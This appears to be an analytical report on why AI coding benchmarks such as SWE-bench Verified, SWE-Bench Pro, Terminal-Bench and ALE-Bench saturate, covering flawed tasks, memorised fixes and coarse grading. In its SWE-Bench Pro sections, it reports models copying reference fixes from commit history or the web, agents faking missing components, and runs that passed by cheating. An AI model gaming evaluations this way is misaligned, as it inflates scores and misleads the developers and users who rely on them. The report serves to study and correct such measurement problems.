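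| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 of 82 (63%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 of 82 (70%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 of 82 (73%) |

These figures are minimums. If Mythos Preview failed ten of the sound tasks, it passed 61 or 62 of the flawed ones. So models can pass most of the flawed tasks, and 83.6% is not a hard limit. The models may have remembered the developers' fix or guessed what the developers would do. Some of the tasks may also have been fairer than the auditors thought.

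### Guesses, thoroughness and 31 unlikely successes

A model could plausibly guess what some narrow tests require. The pylint tests import another function, `get_visibility`, from the same file, so a model that follows the project's naming habits might well choose `get_annotation`. OpenAI acknowledges that some models could guess the name. A model could hardly guess the scikit-learn warning, which was a full sentence. It is unknown where the 82 tasks fall between these extremes.

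A model may pass wide tests by doing more than the task asks. For example, a model that set out to repair the whole of `nthroot_mod` could add support for non-prime p. Stronger models may do this more often, which would make some flawed tasks hard but not impossible. But unrequested additions can also make a model fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes failures on a different coding benchmark, DeepSWE, where the model added input checks that the task did not require and the hidden tests rejected the result.

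The best evidence of remembered solutions comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, involves Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2, noted that the code it was given might date from just before then, and decided to implement the parameter. It also expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

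So the model did use something from its training data, but it recalled a fact from Django's public release notes rather than copying the fix. An experienced Django developer might know the same fact, and it would help with real work on Django. It would not help with a company's private code, which many buyers of coding tools have in mind when they look at the score.

OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of the 31, so others may have been lucky guesses or errors of judgement by the auditors. Still, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, which matters for scores below the ceiling too. No model had scored above 80.9% at the time, so GPT-5.2 solved at most about 404 tasks. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed ones and counted towards its score, it failed at least 44 of the 418 sound tasks. A model can therefore score 80% partly by solving flawed tasks unfairly, while still failing dozens of sound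 ones.

We could learn a lot about how Mythos Preview passed the tests if we knew whether they were mainly narrow or mainly wide. But OpenAI published its finding without labels for the individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Outsiders therefore cannot separate a model's results on the 82 flawed tasks from its results on the rest.

### The contamination probe

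After seeing signs of contamination in its own models, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized any of the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned them. For every task, it received the identifier, description, tests and developers' fix (the "gold patch"), then had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details of the task. It could change the instructions, the questions and the opening words of the target's reply, and adapt its approach after each turn.

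A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because the interrogator knew the fix and might have revealed it, a second judge checked the strong cases for leaks. OpenAI then manually reviewed the examples it published.

GPT-5.2 received the identifier of a Django task and part of a sentence from its description. It named the right file and function, and reproduced the added condition, which makes the login code return early when the username or password is missing. Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier. It described a bug that let usernames end in a line break, and gave the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change. A good programmer could work out the correction, which replaces `$` with `\Z`, but could not work out the line numbers or tell from the identifier what the task was about.

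The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence. The model quoted four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, and the comment above them word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code. Knowing them shows that the model trained on Astropy, but not by itself that it had seen the solution. During the task, the model could also have read the same lines in the repository.

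OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. Its probe does not measure how many points this exposure adds to their scores, and OpenAI published selected examples but no count of affected tasks. A model may also recall a fix after 15 turns of prompting but fail to produce it when solving the task, or recall a fix that it could easily have worked out. Measuring the benefit requires a comparison between tasks where memory can help and similar tasks where it can't.

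### How many points memory adds

Models can do well on simple tests of memory partly by guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on material from outside the benchmark. The difference is a better indication of memory than the 76%. The paper also cites a manual check which found that, for about a third of successful patches, the solution was in the issue text or its comments, where a model could copy it without remembering anything.

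Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested four models on original and disguised versions of the same tasks, and all four did worse on the disguised ones. To disguise a task, they reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer converted the model's commands back into the original names, so the real tests could still grade the result.

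| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on the full benchmark. Among the three models tested on the full set, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two points or less. This suggests that the models rely more on familiarity with well-known projects than on recognising particular tasks. On one Django task, the agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same patch both times.

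Programmers also use names to understand what code does, so the disguise could have made the tasks harder even for someone who had never seen them. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation only weakly, because losing about a quarter of its successes, as the model had on SWE-bench Verified, would have meant solving only four or five fewer tasks.

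Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, instead removed tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen in training. Developers usually train code models on recent copies of public projects, so the test was whether the fix was still in the project when the model's training data ended. For most of the leading submissions, this removed 326 of the 500 tasks and left 174. The scores of the top ten submissions as of October 2025 fell by 5.2 to 11.8% relative to their original values, or about 4 to 8 percentage points. Scores for models from 2023 fell much more, by up to 42.5%.

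Wu and colleagues also report relative drops of over 20% on tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, and infer that models depend more on memory when bugs are harder. There are too few tasks to support that inference. The top submission solved 19 of 42 such tasks before the filter and 9 of 25 after it. At the earlier rate it would have solved about 11 of the 25, a difference of about two tasks. The remaining tasks may also be contaminated, since a model could have trained on older copies that still contained the fix.

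A model that has seen a fix can still fail the task. The top ten submissions all failed 30 tasks whose fixes the models had probably seen, and on 16 of those tasks they looked in the wrong part of the code. Stronger models may make better use of what they have seen. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks about writing safe code and confirmed 38 cases of what it calls cheating. In nearly all of them, the model had reproduced the project's real fix from memory.

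These studies suggest that familiarity raised the scores of the models they tested by between 4 and 14 points. Mythos Preview scored 10.3 points above the estimated ceiling, so memory could explain much of that gap. But those models are all much weaker than Mythos Preview, and the effect may be quite different for it.

### Anthropic's memorisation screens

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the developers' fix and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patch came from memory. The auditing model looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, and was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged patches that repeated the comments in the original fix. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

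There is no obvious cut-off for such a probability, so Anthropic recalculated the scores at every possible one. At its reference cut-off of 0.7, the screen removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data. Anthropic concluded that memory does not explain the improvement.

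It still acknowledged some memorisation. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. This fits with Mythos Preview having memorised some difficult tasks that the older models could not solve.

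The screen is good evidence that Mythos Preview is a better programmer than Opus 4.6, so OpenAI's claim that gains on this benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work seems too strong for these two models. But the screen does not show how Mythos Preview got past 83.6%. Suppose it solved all 418 sound tasks, plus 52 flawed ones from memory, and the screen removed exactly those 52, about 10% of the benchmark. It would then have solved 418 of the remaining 448 tasks, or 93.3%, almost the same as before. For its lead to narrow by no more than 3.5 points, Opus 4.6 would have had to pass about 30 of the same 52 tasks. That is plausible, given that GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

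The screen can also miss remembered solutions. Wu and colleagues decided against comparing patches with the original fix because a model can arrive at a similar patch from clues in the issue, or remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently. The screen could easily miss GPT-5.2's `edit_only` solution, since the model remembered only that the parameter existed and wrote the code itself.

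Anthropic has published less about its later screens. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post about the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, quotes a footnote saying that Anthropic's screens flagged some problems and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when they were excluded. The post criticizes the footnote for not identifying those problems or giving the score without them. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refers back to the Mythos Preview screen, and the September card for Fable 5.1 no longer lists SWE-bench Verified among its results. Ganhotra argues that developers who know that one part of a benchmark is cleaner should also publish a score for that part. OpenAI's remedy was to recommend SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too.

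### Why developers report higher scores than the public leaderboard

Scores also depend on elicitation, which developers tailor to their own models. The public leaderboard compares models using a common, deliberately simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. According to the SWE-bench website, this harness reached 65% in July 2025 with 100 lines of Python.

The choice of harness once made a large difference to scores. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. It concluded that because other people can improve the software around a model after its release, a risk assessment has to allow for later scores being higher than the first.

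The difference is now smaller, but it still varies between models. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a collection of published results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% with mini-SWE-agent and at 78.2% and 79% with two fuller harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.4% with mini-SWE-agent and 76% with the best of the three. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.5 as 80.9%. Repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues showed that gaps of two or three points could be chance, but the 7.6-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 is harder to attribute to chance.

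Reasoning effort also affects scores. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview at maximum reasoning effort, while Chen, Yang and colleagues used mini-SWE-agent with default settings. Under those settings, GPT-5.1 wrote only about 2,200 tokens per task and solved 44.6% of tasks, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash wrote about 14,500 and solved 72.8%. Default settings can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is, although they may be closer to what a new customer gets. Prompts seem to matter less for recent models. Opus 4.6 scored 81.42% with a modified prompt and 80.8% in Anthropic's comparison table.

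Evaluators do not always use the same tasks, either. Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The 16 it omits make up 3.2% of the benchmark, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

Tech Jack Solutions reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, measured Claude Fable 5 at 95.00%, the same as Anthropic's figure. This agreement makes it unlikely that Anthropic's set-up inflated the score, but Vals AI used the same public tasks, so any advantage from remembered solutions would raise both scores.

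## SWE-Bench Pro: a harder replacement that reached its limit in months

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which was designed to have fairer tasks and keep them out of training data. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

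### What Scale AI changed

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) and have the same format as those in SWE-bench Verified.

To limit contamination, the researchers bought private code from startups and took public code only from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL. These licences oblige anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms, and the researchers expected this to deter AI companies from training on the code. The deterrent is only legal, since the code is still easy to download. The 731 public tasks come from 11 projects. Another 858 tasks, from 12 other projects, remain unpublished so that Scale AI can later check whether models have been tuned to the public ones. The remaining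 276 come from 18 startup codebases, and Scale AI publishes only the scores on them.

The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded such small edits, and the reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across four files. The public tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

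To make the grading fairer, people rewrote each problem description and added a list of requirements. Where the tests expect particular function or class names, the task states them. This would have helped with the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests import a function that the description never mentions. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without. But the writers based the requirements on the tests and the reference solution, so a carelessly written list can reveal part of the answer.

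### How much of the rise came from looser limits

The 23.3% matches GPT-5's result at medium reasoning effort, in runs that Deng and colleagues limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Anthropic reported the 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, as an average over five trials at maximum effort.

Scores depend heavily on the limits. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% with the caps and 42.7% on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which allows 250 turns and has no cost cap. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 25.9% to 36.3%. The leaderboard's top score in its early months, 43.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is therefore a better starting point than 23.3% for measuring the rise to 80.3%. The rise is then about 37 points instead of 57.

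### The July 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks (39%) as possibly broken, based on each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In the first review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, opened each project, ran tests and studied the failed attempts. Access to the project helped them distinguish a real omission from an ambiguity that a programmer could resolve by reading nearby code. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

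In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own view from its description, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Most of the faults were of four kinds. Overly strict tests, underspecified prompts and misleading prompts can all make a correct solution fail. The first two are what the February audit called narrow and wide tests. Misleading prompts steer the model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, where the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

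The remaining kind, low-coverage tests, can let an incomplete solution pass. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale AI and Reflection AI's repaired version of the benchmark, gives an example from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task asks for a new cache, but the tests check only how the cache handles errors, so one that never stores or returns anything passes.

OpenAI did not recommend another benchmark this time. It called for new ones written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

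### Why 30% broken does not mean a 70% ceiling

Low-coverage tests raise the scores of models that do incomplete work, but they do not lower the effective ceiling, because a fully capable model does complete work and passes them anyway. To estimate the ceiling, we should therefore subtract only the tasks that may reject correct solutions.

The agent-assisted review flagged low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4%. The table shows these percentages as numbers of tasks.

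| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Of these, mainly low coverage | 30 | 69 |
| May reject correct solutions | 170 (23.3%) | 180 (24.6%) |
| Highest fair score | 76.7% | 75.4% |

The reviews' counts of broken tasks differ by 49, mostly because of low coverage. They nearly agree on how many tasks may be unfair to a capable model, with counts of 170 and 180. Mythos 5's 80.3% corresponds to 587 solved tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of these tasks by the first count (15%) or 36 by the second (20%). The share on SWE-bench Verified was 73% or more, so fewer passes here need to be explained by guesses, remembered solutions or over-strict reviewers.

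The estimate could be off in either direction. The engineers often found several faults in one task, so some of the 69 low-coverage tasks may also have tests that reject correct work, which would lower the ceiling. The 445 unflagged tasks went through only the automated filter. It relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it is good at finding tests that are too strict but poor at finding lenient ones, which let faulty work pass.

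An independent audit of 100 random tasks, published the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, had found the tests far more lenient. Its author, who used Claude for the analysis, found many tests that barely checked the requested behaviour. One task was to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. The audit also found requirement lists that went well beyond what the tests checked. In a flipt task, the tests required behaviour caused by a bug in the project, so a correct "is not one of" operator would fail. The author urged people not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro.

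The repair project supports the estimate of unfair rejections. It found requirements missing from the instructions in 141 tasks and contradictions between instructions and tests in another 15, together 21% of the benchmark. The project repaired or discarded 480 tasks in all (66%), but that figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of the 480, the only specific change was to grading files, often just to run fewer irrelevant tests, and many of these changes may never have affected a grade.

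### Solutions in the commit history

Some models also passed tasks by finding the existing fix in the project's history. Git, the system that stores these projects, records each change as a commit. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original harness reset the code to its state before the fix but left the later commits in the repository, so an agent could list them and copy the fix.

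Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most models did not, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). Models can also learn to do this during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model at the AI developer Poolside whose score rose by about 20 points to roughly 64% over one weekend of training because it had learned to search the history.

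An agent with internet access can find the same fix online. Jain measured both routes at Cursor, the AI code editor company, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent read all 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it took the fix from the commit history. In 63% of the successful runs, the model used a fix it had retrieved.

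Jain then deleted the history and blocked internet access except to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, but its own model had the largest drop.

The drop is much smaller than the amount of copying. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks with open access and had retrieved the fix on about 400 of them, but it passed only about 103 fewer when access was closed. It could therefore solve roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks without retrieving the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for an unnamed frontier model, which copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. Opus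 4.6 may likewise have been able to solve many tasks without copying, which would explain why it read the history fairly often in Datacurve's runs but lost almost nothing in Cursor's, although the two set-ups differed.

These drops depend on the set-up. Jain notes that models looked for the fix more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that programmers normally consult, so some of the lost passes may have been legitimate.

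Copying seems to have raised developers' published scores less than it raised Cursor's scores in runs with open access. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8, which is lower than Cursor's score with access closed. CAIS hid the history, blocked GitHub and compared its results with the developers' figures.

| Model | CAIS, access restricted | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | 51.6% |
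| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4, in Codex | 54.7% | 57.7% |

If copying had added 14 points to the developers' figures, the restricted runs should have scored far lower. Mythos 5's 80.3% appears in the same table as Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8, so copying probably added little to it too, though this is an inference from weaker models.

Copying can still change a ranking, because models do it at different rates. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index from May 2026. It switched to DeepSWE in June because, The Decoder reports, some models had copied solutions from the commit history. After the switch, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro subset. Jain also found generally smaller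 drops for GPT models, which fits the explanation that copying had affected the ranking. However, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE contain different tasks and may favour different models for other reasons.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the index lets agents use the internet on its current software-engineering test, but an attempt scores zero if a check finds that the agent looked up the original solution. Internet access makes the test closer to how programmers work, but this approach depends on the check catching every case of copying.

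### What the rise still shows

A good part of the improvement is real. Anthropic's own scores rose by 15.8 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. The runs with restricted access show almost the same gain, from 56.7% at CAIS to 73.0% at Cursor, although the two used different harnesses. Scores have also risen on the private startup code, which models could not have found online and are unlikely to have trained on. The best score there was 17.8% in 2025, for Claude Opus 4.1. Morph, a vendor of coding tools, now lists 51.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Looser limits may account for some of that rise too.

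The repaired benchmark is the best measure of the models' progress. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that automated audits had flagged. They corrected instructions but did not change tests to match the new instructions, and the team discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve each corrected task from the text alone. The final set has 642 tasks. During a run, the agent can connect only to the model, and the grader applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project.

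That last precaution mattered because some agents that could not download a software component built a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in the agents' own containers but failed in the fresh copies.

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the repaired tasks, or 99.4%. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page that tracks published scores, lists it at 79.2% on the original benchmark. So most of its failures on the original came from flaws in the tasks, and a score near 80% was already close to saturation. Models could still have memorised some of the solutions, because the public fixes are older than the models.

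The repaired set still separates weaker systems, which score as low as 87.2%. It includes 51 tasks selected as hard, each of which at least two of five model families had failed. GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of these and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30, although the two tie on the other 591 tasks, but even the hard tasks are not enough to rank the top four systems.

Developers still report scores on the original benchmark, and those scores are now well above the estimated ceiling. LLM Reference lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 81.2% and its successor, Fable 5.2, at 93.0%. The 11.8-point gain is hard to attribute to better programming, because Fable 5.1 had already solved 99.1% of the repaired tasks. If the 93.0% refers to the 731 public tasks, Fable 5.2 passed at least 119 of the 170 that the agent-assisted review considered unfair. It may be better at guessing what the hidden tests check for, or may have remembered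 or looked up more of the fixes. Anthropic may also have corrected its copy of the benchmark, as Alibaba's Qwen team did before reporting its own scores.

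## Pass-or-fail grading: ALE-Bench and Terminal-Bench scored again

Developers usually respond to a saturated benchmark by repairing its tasks or writing harder ones. Dong, Zhan and Hu examined the scoring instead in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (November 2026). They rescored published runs of eight benchmarks in different ways and concluded that much of the saturation comes from pass-or-fail grading, which is often too coarse to separate the best agents and gives no credit for work that exceeds the pass mark.

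Replacing a benchmark also makes progress harder to track. The researchers examined 57 model cards, the reports that developers publish with major models. Only a third of the agent benchmark results in these cards could be compared with results for the same developer's previous flagship model.

### Tiers instead of ranks

A tier is a group of agents whose benchmark results do not differ significantly. To find the tiers, the researchers start with the best agent and go down the ranking until they reach one that is significantly worse. That agent leads the second tier, and they repeat the process from there. To decide what counts as significant, they repeatedly shuffle the agents' results within each task. If the agents are equally good, it doesn't matter which result belongs to which agent, so the shuffled data show how large a gap chance can produce. The procedure tests all pairs together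 and keeps the probability of any false split at about 5%.

In September 2026, the top ten agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scored between 76% and 80%. The scores above 90% discussed earlier come from developers' own reports. The ten agents spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, whereas two years earlier the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. The method can usually detect a gap of about 6.3 points, but the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4. Bjarnason and colleagues showed that repeated runs of a single agent can differ by more than that, so rerunning all ten could easily change their order.

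Together, the ten agents solved 91% of the benchmark, about 455 tasks, but the best of them solved fewer than 400, so even the best agent had room to improve. Some of that room probably comes from unfair tasks, though. If only 418 tasks are sound, as OpenAI's audit suggests, at least 37 of the 455 have flawed tests or descriptions.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a test that considers only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. Among the top thirty agents, two agents next to each other in the ranking typically had different results on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by one. With 61 such tasks, the totals have to differ by about 1.96 × √61 ≈ 15 tasks, or 3 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The test found no significant difference in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. On the full original SWE-bench,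 which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider spread of scores, it found a significant difference in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

Removing the tasks that all the leaders solve makes the ranking look clearer but does not improve it. When the researchers kept only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty differed, the spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The test still did not separate any neighbours in the ranking, because the removed tasks had contributed little to the comparisons.

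The number of tiers depends on the statistical rule. *Coding Agents Have Converged* puts 8 of the top 30 agents in the first tier, or 19 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Dong and colleagues put 23 there, using a copy of the leaderboard from a month later. Even the single tier for the top ten is uncertain, since it split in two in 59% of their random resamples of the tasks. Agents in the same tier may still differ in ability by an amount too small to detect with 500 tasks.

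### Wrong patches that pass

Some of the passes behind these rankings are also mistakes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran, then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests and added new tests to catch them.

In one Django task, the program has to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they fail when the password is a number.

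The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty agents. The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had incorrect logic and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

Stronger tests can also be too strict. On 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests at first required details specific to the developers' solution, and the researchers corrected them. Without those tasks, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches. The password example is debatable, because the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention numeric passwords. The true share of wrong patches may therefore be somewhat below 19.8%.

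Dong and colleagues used the strengthened tests to correct the leaderboard. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, but the share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. If two agents both scored 78% and the tests rejected 10.8% of one agent's passes and 23.2% of the other's, their corrected scores would be 69.6% and 59.9%, a gap large enough to detect. Differences like this reduced the first tier of the top thirty from 23 agents to 5.

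Agents next to each other in the ranking remained too close to separate, because most agents lost similar shares of their passes. The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, and deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. Better tests therefore help identify the leading group, but do not establish an order within it.

Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, had a similar effect at the top. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the tasks and published a corrected version, 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. On the official leaderboard, Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the top five entries scored between 85.8% and 87.4% in September 2026, and their margins of error overlapped. Computing resources alone can shift scores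 by more than this 1.6-point range. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on version 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least.

### ALE-Bench with a pass mark

More tasks and better tests can make a pass-or-fail score more precise, but they cannot show differences between runs that all pass easily. ALE-Bench normally has no pass mark, so it can show how much information pass-or-fail grading can lose.

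*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) is built from 40 programming contests held by AtCoder, a Japanese company. In one problem, contestants write a program that chooses delivery requests on a map and plans a short route through all the pickup and drop-off points. Nobody knows the best possible route, so contestants can keep improving their solutions. The benchmark ranks each AI solution among those of the human contestants and converts the rank into a performance score, usually between 0 and 3,500. In the original paper, the best model averaged 1,044 with one attempt, and the human average was 1,260.

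By late 2026, nearly half of the published runs beat the median human. The official scores separate the top ten of 145 models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail, counting a run as a pass if it reached the median human's level. Under this grading, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten were all in one tier.

To find out where pass-or-fail grading lost information, the researchers first gave partial credit to runs below the median human but no extra credit for exceeding that level. The top ten still formed one tier. When they kept failures at zero and gave extra credit only above the median human, all three tiers returned. The exact number of tiers is uncertain with only 40 problems, but the researchers' graded score produced at least two in 99.6% of resamples, while pass-or-fail grading always produced one.

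Like the experimental median-human pass mark, Stanford AIMS Lab's published *ALE-Bench* dataset reduces ALE-Bench results to pass or fail. It records only whether the judge accepted each submission. Two models tie at 100%, and o4-mini-high, a small model from 2025, scores 98%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 96%. In the original paper, o4-mini-high averaged 841 on the contest scale, well below the human average.

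### The numbers that Terminal-Bench discards

Some pass-or-fail tests measure the quality of a solution but leave the measurement out of the result. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query, compares the time with a limit and records only a pass or a failure. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks compare a measured quantity with a limit.

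They ran 13 of these tasks again, changing the tests only to print the measurement. Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs in total. Pass-or-fail grading placed GPT-5.3-Codex below Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could not separate those three.

The three tied models sometimes produced very different work. One task was to speed up a program for managing investments, and all their attempts passed. The median speedup was 1.3-fold for two of the models, about the same as the reference solution, and 10.9-fold for Opus 5. On another task, recovering a machine-learning model, the median squared error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 37-fold difference. Overall, 69% of passing runs did better than the reference solution.

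The evidence for an overall ranking is weaker. The measurements separated Opus 5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the pass-or-fail results had not, but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared only passing runs. Three attempts per task are enough to reveal a tenfold difference on one task, but not to rank the models reliably across all 13 tasks. The printed numbers also made two GPT-5.3-Codex runs stand out, both of which had passed by cheating.

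### A score with room above the reference

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for tasks with a measurable result:

s = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base),

where J is the run's result, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. The score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference. Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 3 becomes 3. A solution that fails the correctness checks also scores 0, however fast it is.

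If an expert makes the original program twice as fast and a model makes it four times as fast, the model scores log 4 / log 2 = 2. The table compares this score with a pass mark at the expert's level.

| Speed of the model's version | Graded score | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 2 (same as the expert) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 (4 before the limit) | 1 |

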